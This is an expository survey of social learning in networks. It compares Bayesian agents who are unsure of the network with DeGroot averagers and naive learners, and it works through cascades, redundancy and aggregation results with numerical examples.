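# Learning from others in an uncertain network: Bayesian models compared with DeGroot averaging and naive learning

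## Learning from other people, and why it matters whom they listened to

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of theory, defines social learning roughly as revising beliefs after watching what other people do, seeing how it turned out for them, or talking to them. Its examples include patients who turn down a good donor kidney because earlier patients in the queue turned it down, and voters who rally to whoever won the first primaries. Imitation makes sense in such cases because other people often know something, but they have usually been watching other people too. Ten refusals of a kidney may reflect ten separate judgements, or one judgement and nine patients who went along with it, and the eleventh patient can't tell which from the refusals alone.

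By the 1970s, sociologists and statisticians were writing down mechanical rules for how opinions spread through a network, the best known of which is repeated averaging. Economists began modeling large groups mainly in the early 1990s, using agents who apply Bayes' rule to work out what other people's choices reveal. In the Bayesian approach, agents may also have to infer the network itself.

### The basic terms

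The *state* is the unknown fact that everyone is trying to learn. Suppose it is the colour of a bag. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose between a blue bag, in which 70% of the balls are blue, and a red bag, in which 70% are red. Each person draws one ball, looks at it in secret and puts it back. The ball's colour is a *private signal*, which is noisy evidence about the state that only one person receives. Here the signal is 70% accurate.

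An agent's *neighbourhood* is the set of agents whose actions or opinions she observes. In Lobel and Sadler's (2015) *Information diffusion in networks through social learning*, neighbourhoods are random, so each agent sees her own and must form beliefs about everyone else's. *Network uncertainty* means not knowing who observes whom outside one's own neighbourhood. Much of the theory leaves it out. Breza, Chandrasekhar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2018), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees?*, point to several standard models in which agents are explicitly or tacitly assumed to know the whole network.

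*Redundancy* is overlap between observed opinions that rest on the same underlying signal. Lobel and Sadler give the example of two friends who buy the same discount coupon. If the friends know each other well, the earlier purchase may have strongly influenced the later one, so an onlooker learns less from the pair than from two unconnected purchases. Two onlookers who see the same purchases can reasonably draw different conclusions if only one of them knows about the friendship.

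How hard it is to detect redundancy depends on timing and on how much people tell each other. In *sequential learning*, each agent acts once, in order, after observing some of the agents who acted before her. In *repeated learning*, the same neighbours exchange opinions or guesses round after round, so an agent's own signal can come back to her through them and seem like new information. With *coarse communication*, agents observe only a discrete guess or action ("blue", "I bought it") and not the belief behind it, so they can't distinguish someone who is 51% sure from someone who is 99% sure.

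### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds are a ratio of probabilities: a 70% chance of blue is odds of 7 to 3. In this form Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

$$\frac{P(\text{blue}\mid \text{evidence})}{P(\text{red}\mid \text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{blue})}{P(\text{red})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid \text{blue})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid \text{red})}$$

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than the other. Drawing a blue ball has probability 0.7 if the bag is blue and 0.3 if the bag is red, so it multiplies the odds that the bag is blue by 7/3. Drawing a red ball multiplies those odds by 3/7, so drawing one of each leaves them unchanged.

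Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of that evidence *given the earlier evidence* and a blue bag, divided by the same probability for a red bag. When two people draw separately from one bag, only the bag's colour connects their draws. Once that colour is fixed, one person's ball gives no information about the other's, so a second blue ball multiplies the odds by another 7/3. A copied guess leaves the odds unchanged, because the copier would have said "blue" after hearing "blue" whatever the bag, which makes both probabilities 1 and the multiplier 1.

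Theorists often take logarithms to turn the product into a sum. Bikhchandani and colleagues write an agent's belief as the sum of a social term, for everything she infers from other people, and a private term, for her own signal. Counting a signal twice then means adding the same number twice.

### Two neighbours who both guess blue

Carol has not yet drawn a ball. She hears Ann, then Bob, guess "blue". Ann guessed from her own ball. Bob either guessed from his own ball or repeated Ann's guess, and Carol does not know which.

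If Bob guessed independently, the odds on blue are 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of about 84%. If he copied, they stay at 7/3, which is 70%. Now suppose Carol thought copying and independence equally likely before anyone spoke. She needs the probability of hearing "blue" twice in each of four cases, which also start out equally likely:

| | The bag is blue | The bag is red |
|---|---|---|
| Bob guessed from his own ball | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
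| Bob copied Ann | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The four entries add up to 1.58, and the two under "blue" add up to 1.19, so the probability that the bag is blue is 1.19/1.58, or about 75%. Bob's guess multiplied the odds by only 1.3, whereas an independent guess would have multiplied them by 2.3.

The same table also gives the probability that Bob copied. The "copied" row adds up to 1.00, and 1.00/1.58 is about 63%. Carol began with a 50% suspicion that Bob had copied, and hearing the two of them agree raised it to 63%, because a copier always agrees with his source and an independent guesser agrees only 58% of the time. This is also why her belief in blue is 75% rather than 77%, which is halfway between 70% and 84%. If Bob had guessed "red", Carol would have known that he had not copied, and the two guesses would have cancelled out.

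From here on, beliefs about the state and beliefs about the network change together. If Carol now draws a red ball, her probability of blue falls to 57% and her probability that Bob copied rises to 67%. The ball is not direct evidence of who listened to whom, but it makes it more likely that Ann was wrong. If she was, Bob's agreement is easier to explain by copying than by a second misleading draw.

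Hearing more neighbours agree can make Carol less sure. Suppose ten people all say "blue", and Carol thought it equally likely beforehand that all ten used their own balls or that nine of them copied the first. Someone who took the guesses as independent would be more than 99.9% sure of blue. Carol should be about 71% sure, which is less than she was after two guesses. Even from a blue bag, ten independent draws would all come up blue only about 3% of the time, so the agreement is mostly a sign of copying, and she should be 97% sure that nine of them copied.

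Part of the trouble is that Bob reports only a guess, not how confident he is. If he reasoned by Bayes' rule and reported his belief as a number, he would say 70% after his own blue ball alone, 84% after a blue ball and Ann's guess, and 50% after a red ball and Ann's guess. Carol could then work out what he had seen, which she can't do from the word "blue" because he could say it in all three cases. Reporting numbers doesn't help if Bob only repeats Ann, because Carol can't tell a 70% copied from Ann from a 70% based on his own ball.

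### Herds and cascades

The Bayesian literature began with a failure that can occur even when everyone knows who observed whom. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates it with an example he credits to an anonymous referee. A hundred people choose in turn between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. A has a 51% prior chance of being the better one. Each diner has a private signal of equal quality, and 99 of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner's signal cancels what she infers from that choice, so she falls back on the 51% and goes to A as well. She would have done so with either signal, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice. He therefore faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after him. All hundred eat at A, although their pooled signals make it practically certain that B is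 better. If the second diner had followed her own signal, the third would have gone to B and the rest would have followed. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the others by sensibly following the first diner a "herd externality".

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, reached the same idea independently. An *informational cascade* occurs when an agent's best action no longer depends on her private signal. In their simplest version, retold here with the bag, everyone sees all earlier guesses and knows that everyone else did too. Ann guesses the colour of her ball. If she says "blue", Bob also says "blue" if his ball is blue, and tosses a coin if it is red, because the evidence is then exactly balanced. If Carol hears "blue" twice, the calculation is the same as in the table, because Bob in effect copies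 Ann half the time. Before Carol counts her own ball, her odds on blue are about 3 to 1. A red ball would lower them to 1.3 to 1, which still favours blue, so she says "blue" whatever she draws. Dan therefore learns nothing from her guess and does the same, as does everyone after him.

For signals of accuracy *p*, the probability that the crowd settles on the right answer is

$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

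If each person's ball indicates the right colour 70% of the time, a crowd of a million settles on the right colour 75% of the time and on the wrong one 25% of the time. That is five percentage points better than a person alone with one ball. If people could see each other's balls instead of hearing their guesses, later people would become practically certain of the right colour. Cascades also start quickly, and the chance that ten people guess without starting one is about 0.04%.

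A *herd* is a looser notion than a cascade and means only that everyone acts alike from some point on. People who could see all the balls would also form a herd, on the right answer, so uniform behaviour does not by itself show that learning has failed. Fragility distinguishes a cascade in the simple model. A thousand identical guesses rest on little more evidence than the first two, and showing one extra ball in public can be enough to make the next person's own draw influence their guess again.

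Everyone in this example can work out exactly how little information the thousandth guess adds. Without that knowledge, a queue outside a restaurant is harder to interpret. Lobel and Sadler imagine a long line at one restaurant and almost nobody at the other. The people in line may have arrived one at a time, each weighing a private opinion against the growing queue, in which case some of them probably had strong reasons to join it. They may also have arrived together on a tour bus and followed the guide. What a passer-by should conclude about the food depends on how likely she thinks each explanation is.

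### Three kinds of agent, and a different sort of doubt

Researchers have mostly compared three ways of handling such a situation. A Bayesian who is unsure of the network assigns probabilities both to the state and to who listened to whom, and revises them together, as Carol did. An averager follows the *DeGroot rule*, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, and averages her own and her neighbours' previous opinions with fixed weights, without considering where those opinions came from. A reasoner who makes the error of *redundancy neglect* draws Bayesian inferences from each opinion but treats overlapping opinions as independent.

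After hearing Ann's and Bob's guesses, the Bayesian arrives at 75%. The reasoner who ignores redundancy arrives at 84%, whether or not there is a tour bus. An averager who treats each guess as a belief of 70%, and gives weight only to these two neighbours, stays at 70%, because an average can't be more extreme than its most extreme input. This is right if Bob copied, but too low if he did not.

Uncertainty about the network is easy to confuse with uncertainty about other people's rationality. Suppose Carol knows that Bob heard Ann but doesn't know what he did with the information. He might be an imitator who repeats whatever he hears, or a stubborn man who trusts only his own ball. If she thinks these equally likely, every number in the table stays the same, 75% for blue and 63% for imitation, even though she has no doubt about the network. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*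 (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) presents a repeated-learning model with this kind of doubt. Its agents see their neighbours' guesses each round. Some are Bayesians, and others are DeGroot types who follow the majority of their neighbours' last guesses. The Bayesians do not know which type each of the others is.

An agent may be unsure who hears whom, or unsure whether others copy what they hear. It may not be possible to tell from guesses alone which doubt the agent has, but the two have different remedies. A map of who hears whom would show Carol whether Bob could have copied Ann, but not whether he is the sort of person who copies.

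## How doubt about one common source can stop a Bayesian from learning

Knowing who hears whom would have moved Carol's estimate from 75% to either 70% or 84%. Breza and colleagues show, in a model where only one fact about the network is uncertain, that this knowledge can help more in a larger group than any number of extra neighbours.

### The model

The state is now a number θ, such as next month's change in the price of rice. There are *n* + 1 agents, numbered from 0 to *n*. Agent *i* receives a private signal $s_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². Before the signals arrive, everyone regards all values of θ as equally likely. Agents report their best estimates as exact numbers, so coarse communication does not cause the failure to learn.

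Agents 1 and 2 observe nobody and report their own signals. All the others except agent 0 are followers, who all observe agent 1 in network $g^1$ and agent 2 in network $g^2$. A follower *j* who has observed agent *i* has two equally good signals and reports their average, $(s_j+s_i)/2$. Agent 0 comes last and sees everybody's estimate. She knows which estimate is whose and understands the whole arrangement except whether the followers observed agent 1 or agent 2. She gives the two networks prior probabilities $p^1$ and $p^2$.

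Suppose that they listened to agent 1. If agent 0 knows this, she can recover each follower's own signal by doubling his estimate and subtracting $s_1$. She then has *n* + 1 independent signals, and by the law of large numbers their average approaches θ as the crowd grows. In a very large crowd there is a shortcut. The followers' average estimate, *c*, lies halfway between the truth and agent 1's signal, so

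$$\theta = 2c - s_1$$

Agent 0 gives agent 1's estimate a weight of minus one. Every follower's estimate already includes agent 1's signal, and as a Bayesian, agent 0 has to remove this redundancy. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks*, describe this as "anti-imitating" a shared source.

Now suppose agent 0 is certain that the followers listened to agent 2. She makes the same calculation with the wrong signal and arrives at

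$$2c - s_2 = \theta + s_1 - s_2$$

Her error is the gap between the two possible sources' signals. Adding neighbours doesn't shrink this gap, but it makes her more confident of the wrong number.

If agent 0 doesn't know which network she is in, she has two explanations for what she sees. Either the state is $2c - s_1$ and everyone listened to agent 1, or it is $2c - s_2$ and everyone listened to agent 2. Under both explanations, the followers' estimates form a bell curve centred on *c* with variance σ²/4. Observing more followers would show her this curve more precisely but would not help her choose between the explanations. Economists call this an *identification problem*, meaning that more than one explanation fits the data, however much data there is. Knowing how confident the followers were would also not help, because each has two signals' worth of information in either network.

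The paper's Proposition 1 consists of these three cases. Agent 0 learns the state if she sees the network, mislearns it if she is sure of the wrong network, and stays uncertain forever if she does not know which network it is. Her ignorance is plausible, since the paper's survey of Indian villages found that people often had no idea who was connected to whom.

### What is left to go on

Agent 0 is not completely in the dark. Three signals reach her without passing through a follower: her own and those of agents 1 and 2. She can ask which explanation requires them to have missed the state by less. Writing θ′ for the false candidate, $\theta + s_1 - s_2$, her odds in favour of the true network settle in a very large crowd at

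$$\frac{p^1}{p^2}\times\exp\left(\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\Big[(s_i-\theta')^2-(s_i-\theta)^2\Big]\right)$$

The number of followers does not appear in this expression. That is why the odds stay finite and agent 0 never becomes certain.

In an example with a true state of 0, a signal variance of 1 and even prior odds, agent 0's own signal is 0, agent 1's is 0.5 and agent 2's is −0.5. The followers' estimates average 0.25, so the candidate states are 2 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0 and 2 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1. The squared errors of the three signals add up to 0² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 if the state is 0, and 1² + 0.5² + 1.5² = 3.5 if it is 1. Half the difference is 1.5, so the odds in favor of the true network are $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5 to 1. Agent 0 is therefore 82% sure that the state is 0 and 18% sure that it is 1, and her best estimate is 0.18.

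Her beliefs form two narrow peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. Each peak has a standard deviation of about 0.1 with 100 neighbours and about 0.01 with 10,000. Adding neighbours narrows both peaks but never eliminates the smaller one.

Someone who takes the plain average of all the estimates ends up at 0.25, halfway between the truth and agent 1's signal. A Bayesian who is certain of the wrong network ends up at 1. To see whether this ranking is an accident of the numbers, imagine drawing the signals afresh many times, always with a very large crowd, and averaging the squared errors:

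| Agent 0's method | Estimate in the example | Mean squared error, as a multiple of σ² | Independent signals that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian who knows the network | 0 | 0 | no limit |
| Bayesian who gives each network 50% | 0.18 | about 0.09 | about 11 |
| Plain average of all estimates | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Bayesian who is certain of the wrong network | 1 | 2 | half of one |

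The averager's error is half of agent 1's error, so its variance is σ²/4. The confidently wrong Bayesian's error is the difference between two independent errors, so its variance is 2σ², eight times the averager's, even though the averager knows nothing about the network. She would have done better to ignore everyone and trust her own signal.

Over many repetitions, averaging can't do better than the Bayesian who accounts for her doubt. Her estimate minimises expected squared error given everything she has seen, including the reports used to compute the plain average. The average may still be closer on a single occasion. For example, if agent 1's signal happens to be exactly right, so is the average, while the Bayesian's estimate will usually be pulled slightly towards the false candidate.

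The guarantee also assumes that her 50% prior matches how often each network occurs. In the example, the three signals multiply her prior odds on the true network by 4.5, and her odds never change after that. If she had started by giving the true network only a 10% chance, she would have ended at 33%, with an estimate of 0.67, which is much worse than the average. She needs to start at about 40% or higher to beat averaging in this case, so merely allowing that she might be wrong about the network is not enough.

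The Bayesian with even odds never learns the state, but she still does as well as someone with about eleven independent signals, which would satisfy most people. She loses the benefit of everyone else in the crowd.

### How much depends on the set-up

In the model, agent 0 doubts which single source all the followers listened to. Separate doubts about each follower's source would do less damage. Suppose 90% of the followers listened to agent 1 and 10% to agent 2, and agent 0 considers any such split possible. Their estimates cluster around two centres, one halfway between θ and $s_1$ and the other halfway between θ and $s_2$. The higher centre must belong to the source that reported the higher number, so agent 0 can work out θ from a large enough crowd, even though she cannot say for certain whom any particular follower heard. In the example the crowd would have to be very large, because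 the centres are only 0.5 apart and each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5.

A few people with known sources also help more than many with unknown sources. If ten more neighbours, whom agent 0 knows to have listened to nobody, report signals that average 0, the exponent rises from 1.5 to 6.5 and her odds on the true network rise from 4.5:1 to about 665:1.

Adding more candidate sources makes matters worse. If any of her neighbours might be the one whom all the rest heard, the crowd tells agent 0 its centre *c* and nothing else of use. That centre is an estimate of θ with variance σ²/4, as good as four independent signals. Combining it with her own signal gives

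$$\frac{4c+s_0}{5}$$

with a mean squared error of σ²/5, against σ²/4 for the plain average. An averager who happened to put a fifth of the weight on her own signal would match the Bayesian exactly. Averaging compares badly with Bayesian reasoning when the Bayesian has a good idea of where to look for the common source, and hardly at all when she has none.

Knowing the network is not always enough either. Dasaratha and He study sequential learning in which everyone knows the whole network and every action reveals the belief behind it. In one of their examples, an agent's neighbours have all seen one earlier person whom she can't see herself. However many neighbours she observes, she learns less than she would from five independent signals. The arithmetic is the same as in the last case, with up to four signals' worth from the crowd and one of her own. She knows exactly what she should subtract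 but can't observe it, so she must either count the hidden signal too heavily or discount her neighbours' own signals. When they simulated this kind of learning on the Facebook friendship networks of 100 colleges, between a quarter and three quarters of the available signals were wasted, depending on the college.

Agent 0's success with a known network therefore depends on both knowing who the source was and seeing what the source reported.

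### Labelling each signal with its source

Both difficulties arise because a follower blends two signals into one number. In *Dynamics of information exchange in endogenous social networks* (Acemoglu, Bimpikis and Ozdaglar, 2014), agents pass on the signals themselves, each tagged with its source. A message has one slot for each network member's signal, so a signal that arrives by three routes still fills only one slot. How much an agent knows then depends only on the number of distinct signals that have reached her, and redundancy neglect is impossible.

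Their model assumes that everyone knows the network, so it does not show that tags resolve uncertainty about the network. But it is easy to see how they would in agent 0's case. A follower who reports "my signal was 0.3 and agent 1's was 0.5" gives her his own signal directly, so she does not need to reconstruct it, and also tells her which network she is in. Because all the followers share one source, a single honest tag resolves her doubt about all of them, which a million untagged estimates could not do. If each follower might have a different source, one tag would resolve her doubt about only one follower.

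In many models where agents pass on blended opinions, a person whom everyone hears is an obstacle to learning, as agent 1 is here. Tags also make such hubs useful, because the hubs collect signals from many people and pass them on intact. In the 2014 model, where waiting for more information lowers an agent's payoff, a large society learns only if most of its members are a short distance from a hub.

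The remedy requires people to remember every signal and its origin, and to report truthfully. An agent may prefer to mislead her neighbours so that they delay their own decisions and keep gathering information that she can use later. However, whenever honest reporting would lead almost everyone to the right choice, it is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. The field experiment *Treasure Hunt* examined whether people really keep track of sources by comparing tagging with double-counting.

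A less demanding version may be enough in an organisation. Dasaratha and He consider cohorts of employees, each learning from the one before. If senior colleagues also share their private signals with newcomers, as mentors might, this can recover almost all of the lost information.

### Doubt about what the evidence means

Agent 0's trouble has a close relative that involves no network at all, as Breza and colleagues point out. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, consider two people who watch the same endless series of signals, each of them an *a* or a *b*, and want to know whether the state is A or B. If both know that *a* turns up 70% of the time in state A and 30% of the time in state B, the long-run frequency of *a* gives them the answer. But suppose they are not quite sure how the signals work, and think that any frequency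 is at least possible in either state. Once the series has settled down to a frequency *r*, a person's belief in A is

$$P(A\mid r)=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{\pi_B}{\pi_A}\cdot\dfrac{f_B(r)}{f_A(r)}}$$

Here $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the prior probabilities of the two states, and $f_A(r)$ and $f_B(r)$ measure how plausible the frequency $r$ seemed beforehand in each state. As with agent 0's odds, the length of the series no longer appears. The long-run frequency corresponds to the centre of the crowd, which agent 0 also learns exactly, and the doubt about how signals arise corresponds to her doubt about the network.

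This explains how people who have seen the same evidence can go on disagreeing. Two onlookers in agent 0's position who began with 50% and 10% belief in the true network will settle on 0.18 and 0.67 respectively and stay there. A small doubt does little harm in that model, since an onlooker who began 99% sure of the true network would be off by only 0.002.

Two people can end up disagreeing widely even if each has only a tiny doubt that the signals are informative. Suppose one expects the signal *a* to appear 70% of the time in state A and the other expects 73%, each give or take a percentage point, and each allows a 1% chance that the signals mean nothing. If the frequency settles at 70%, the first becomes practically certain of A. The second sees a frequency he expected in neither state, so he concludes that the signals are uninformative and goes back to his prior. Before seeing any signals,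 each was nearly sure that he would learn the truth and that the other would not.

A small doubt about how often messages get changed can stop a person from learning from reports that have passed through many people. *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) models reports of "1" or "0" that pass along chains of people, any of whom may change one into the other, by accident or on purpose. If both kinds of error happen 10% of the time at each step, then after 20 steps 50.6% of messages are "1" when the true state is 1, and 49.4% are when it is 0. A learner who knew the error rates could detect that difference with enough independent chains. But error rates of 10.23% towards "1" and 9.77% towards "0" would also produce 50.6% when the state is 0. Unless she can rule out such a slight bias, more chains won't help her, and as the chains get longer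 her belief approaches what it was before she received any reports.

Her sources in this model are fully independent, so redundancy does not explain her failure to learn. A different kind of tag, showing how many steps each message had travelled, would help. She could then compare the mix of messages after 20 steps with the mix after 21 and estimate the error rates from the change. The number of messages can also be informative when people are more likely to pass on a "1" than a "0". To use it over long distances, though, she has to know how many messages could have reached her, which requires knowing the network.

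## Bayesian learning when each agent's contacts are drawn independently

Agent 0 failed to learn because one unknown fact determined whom every follower had heard. Not knowing the network does much less harm when each person's contacts are drawn independently. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues proved in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2008; journal version 2011) that in most such networks later agents become almost certain to choose correctly, provided that private signals can be arbitrarily strong. This outcome is called *aggregation*.

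### The model and the decision rule

The state is 0 or 1, with equal probability. Agents 1, 2, 3 and so on each guess the state once, in that order, and want only to be right. Before guessing, agent *n* receives a private signal and sees the guesses of her neighbourhood *B(n)*, a set of earlier agents drawn from a probability distribution $Q_n$. Everyone knows all these distributions, but only agent *n* knows which neighbourhood she drew. She also knows which agent made each guess she sees. The draws are independent of one another and of the signals.

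For example, if each agent sees one randomly chosen predecessor, agent 100 may draw agent 57. She doesn't know whom agent 57 saw, only that agent 2 and agent 56 were equally likely.

An agent's *private belief* is the probability she would give to state 1 from her own signal alone. Her *social belief* is the probability she would give to it from her neighbours' guesses alone. If these are *p* and *q*, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, and she chooses 1 when

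$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{q}{1-q}>1,\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad p+q>1$$

In Carol's cascade, her social belief in blue was 75% and a red ball would have given her a private belief of 30%. The sum is 105%, so she would have said "blue" anyway.

### A line in which each agent sees one predecessor

The rule is easiest to follow on a line where each agent sees only the person just before her. Monzón and Rapp (2014), in *Observational learning with position uncertainty*, work through this case with a pair of signal distributions that Acemoglu and colleagues also use. The probability that an agent's private belief in state 1 is *r* or lower is

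$$G_0(r)=2r-r^2\ \text{ in state 0,}\qquad G_1(r)=r^2\ \text{ in state 1}$$

Averaged over the two states, all beliefs between 0 and 1 are equally common, so 2% of agents get a signal strong enough to make them at least 99% sure of one state or the other.

Agent 1 follows her signal. In state 1 she is wrong if her private belief is below a half, which has probability $G_1(1/2)=0.25$. For any later agent, let *e* be her predecessor's error rate. If he chose 1, her social belief is 1 − *e*, so she chooses 1 unless her private belief is below *e*. If he chose 0, her social belief is *e*, and she chooses 1 only if her private belief is above 1 − *e*.

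Suppose that the state is 1. With probability 1 − *e* her predecessor was right, and she goes wrong only if her private belief is below *e*, which has probability $e^2$. With probability *e* he was wrong, and she repeats his mistake if her private belief is below 1 − *e*, which has probability $(1-e)^2$. Her error rate is therefore

$$(1-e)\,e^2+e\,(1-e)^2=e(1-e)=e-e^2$$

By symmetry, the error rate is the same in state 0. It is 25% for the first agent, 18.75% for the second, 15.2% for the third and 12.9% for the fourth, and it falls to about 7% for the tenth, 0.9% for the hundredth and 0.1% for the thousandth. Each agent sees at most one guess, but that guess reflects some of what all the earlier agents knew.

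### The improvement principle

Economists call the general version of this argument the *improvement principle*. An agent can always copy a neighbour, so she never has to do worse than the most reliable person she sees. She can do better by overruling that neighbour when her own signal is strong enough. If private beliefs are *unbounded*, meaning that signals can be arbitrarily strong in either direction, she always has some chance of receiving such a signal, however reliable the neighbour is. Seeing more neighbours can't hurt her on average, because she can ignore all but the best of them.

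Under these conditions, the error rate can't settle above zero. If it settled at 5%, an agent far along the line would see a predecessor who was wrong 5% of the time but would herself be wrong only 4.75% of the time, so the rate would not have settled. The same argument rules out any other positive rate.

For the improvements to add up, people have to see someone fairly recent. The formal condition is *expanding observations*: for every number *K*,

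$$\lim_{n\to\infty} Q_n\Big(\max_{b\in B(n)} b<K\Big)=0$$

For any fixed group at the front of the line, such as the first thousand agents, the chance that a later agent sees nobody outside the group must shrink to zero further down the line. The condition fails if everyone sees only the first thousand agents, because no one can then draw on more than a thousand and one signals. It holds if everyone sees agent 1 and one random predecessor, even though agent 1 is then far over-represented. It also holds in a network split into odd-numbered and even-numbered agents, where neither group sees the other.

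With unbounded private beliefs and expanding observations, aggregation occurs in every equilibrium. Without expanding observations it occurs in none.

Suppose agent *n* sees each predecessor independently with probability $A/(n-1)^C$. If *C* is below 1, later agents have more and more contacts, and aggregation occurs. If *C* equals 1, aggregation fails because the average number of contacts stays at *A* and a fraction $e^{-A}$ of agents see nobody, however late they act. (Here *e* is the constant 2.718, not an error rate.) With *A* = 3, 5% of agents see nobody. With the signals used above, a quarter of these agents guess wrong, which adds only about one percentage point to the overall error rate.

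### What independence contributes

The copying step depends on the independent draws. When agent 100 discovers that she can see agent 57, she needs to know how reliable agent 57 is. She can work out his average accuracy from the distributions, over all the people he might have listened to. Because the draws are independent, the fact that she can see him doesn't change this average:

$$P(x_b=\theta\mid B(n)=B)=P(x_b=\theta)$$

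Here $x_b$ is neighbour *b*'s guess and θ is the state. If others tended to see agent 57 only when he had heard from nobody, his overall accuracy would be a poor guide to how far they should trust him. Independent draws rule this out, so an agent can know how far to trust each neighbour even if he is ignorant of almost the whole network.

Combining several neighbours' choices is much harder than copying one neighbour. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with the same signals, in which everyone knows the network. Agents 2 to 7 see only agent 1, and agent 8 sees all seven. Three of agents 2 to 7 choose 0 and three choose 1. Agent 8's social belief in state 1 is 96.1% if agent 1 chose 0 but 3.9% if agent 1 chose 1, so one more choice of 1 almost convinces her that the state is 0.

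People rarely contradict a source who is right. If agent 1 was right, each of the six had only a 1 in 16 chance of disagreeing with him. If he was wrong, each had a 7 in 16 chance. Three dissenters out of six are far more likely if he was wrong, so agent 8 should believe the opposite of whatever agent 1 chose. This is another case of anti-imitation, with guesses instead of numerical estimates. Because of such reversals, Acemoglu and colleagues could not fully describe equilibrium behaviour and proved their theorem by bounding each agent's error rate from above.

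### Contacts without names, and people who don't know their place in line

Successful learning depends heavily on knowing who made each guess. In *Rational Social Learning by Random Sampling* (2013, circulated since 1998), Smith and Sorensen study agents who see a sample of earlier guesses without knowing whose they are. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, aggregation then fails whenever later agents sample one person too often.

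In a simple case from Monzón and Rapp, everyone sees the guesses of the first agent and their immediate predecessor but can't tell which is which. Suppose the first agent was wrong, which happens 25% of the time with the signals used above. A later agent whose predecessor is right sees one right guess and one wrong one. She has no reason to prefer either, so she follows her own signal and is wrong 25% of the time. If her predecessor is also wrong, she is wrong more often. The overall error rate therefore never falls below 25% of 25%, or about 6%. If agents could tell the two guesses apart, it would fall to zero.

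Monzón and Rapp mainly study people who don't know their position in the sequence of decisions. Someone who sees a stranger with a new smartphone can't tell whether the stranger bought it that morning or on the day it came out, or how many people have already faced the same choice. The improvement principle then no longer holds for every individual. Suppose an agent knows only that she is either second or last in a long line. If she is last, her predecessor is almost certainly right, but she trusts him too little because, as far as she knows, he might be the first agent, so she makes more mistakes than he does.

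The principle still holds on average. Suppose *T* agents follow an initial agent, and each sees the person just before her. None of them knows her position, so they must all use the same cut-off, which is the average error rate *ẽ* of the people they might be seeing. By the calculation above, they improve on those people by $\tilde e^2$ on average. But the observers and the people they observe are the same agents except at the two ends of the line, so the average accuracies of the two groups differ by at most 0.25/*T*. Therefore $\tilde e^2$ is at most 0.25/*T*, and *ẽ* tends to zero as the line gets longer.

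The same reasoning applies to any sampling rule that depends, in the long run, only on how far back people look, so that nobody has a special place in everyone else's sample. Ignorance of position slows learning, but much less than looking too far back does. Monzón and Rapp computed the average accuracy in three cases, which gives these shares of people who choose wrongly:

| Number of people | Sees the previous person, knows own position | Sees the previous person, doesn't know own position | Sees one random earlier person, knows own position |
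|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6% | 11.5% | 15.4% |
| 30 | 6.2% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 4.5% | 11.8% |

A randomly chosen predecessor is, on average, halfway back to the start, so information passes through few people before reaching any one agent and has few chances to improve. Lobel (2009), in *Social Networks*, found that under certain conditions on the signals, the error rate falls as a power of the agent's position when each agent sees the previous one, but only as fast as one over the logarithm of the position when each sees a random predecessor. Aggregation occurs in both networks, but with random sampling it is too slow to matter in practice. With the signals used here, the error rate is below 1% by the hundredth agent when each sees the previous one, whereas with random sampling more than $10^{40}$ people would have to choose before it fell that low.

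### When no signal is very strong

Private beliefs are *bounded* if there is a limit to how strong a signal can be. The balls are an example, since no single draw can move a private belief outside the range from 30% to 70%. With these balls, on a line where each person sees one predecessor, no one guesses better than the first agent. The second agent can copy the first agent's guess or follow her own ball, and each is right 70% of the time. Everyone after her has the same choice, so even the millionth agent is wrong 30% of the time.

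Monzón and Rapp prove a weaker guarantee for bounded signals. Under their sampling rules, people in a long line do at least as well on average as someone who works alone but always receives one of the strongest signals available. Lobel and Sadler call this standard "diffusion." In the ball example, it guarantees only 70% accuracy, because every ball is equally strong evidence.

In most familiar networks, bounded private beliefs rule out aggregation. Acemoglu and colleagues prove this whether everyone sees all earlier guesses, at most one, or those of a fixed number of randomly chosen predecessors, however large that number is. For several contacts, the proof is by contradiction. If aggregation occurred, late guesses would be so reliable that agents would follow unanimous neighbours whatever their own private signals. But there is always some chance that a long run of early agents all receive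 misleading signals and choose wrongly. Everyone after them would then see unanimous neighbours and follow them, so late guesses could not be that reliable.

Some random networks avoid this problem. Suppose that agent *n* sees nobody with probability 1/*n* and otherwise sees everyone before her. Once a herd has formed among people drawing balls, only someone who has seen nobody will break with it. She does so if her ball disagrees with the herd, which happens 30% of the time when the herd is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. Later agents can therefore tell whether the herd is right by how often people break with it. There are infinitely many isolated agents, because the sum of 1/*n* is infinite, yet the chance that agent *n* is one of them shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Aggregation therefore occurs, but extremely slowly. On average, only about 14 of the first million agents see nobody,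 so one would expect around four breaks from a correct herd and ten from a wrong one.

The theorem depends on the isolated agents being chosen at random. If the prime-numbered agents saw nobody, they would give the others plenty of evidence but would continue to be wrong 30% of the time, and aggregation requires every late agent to be reliable.

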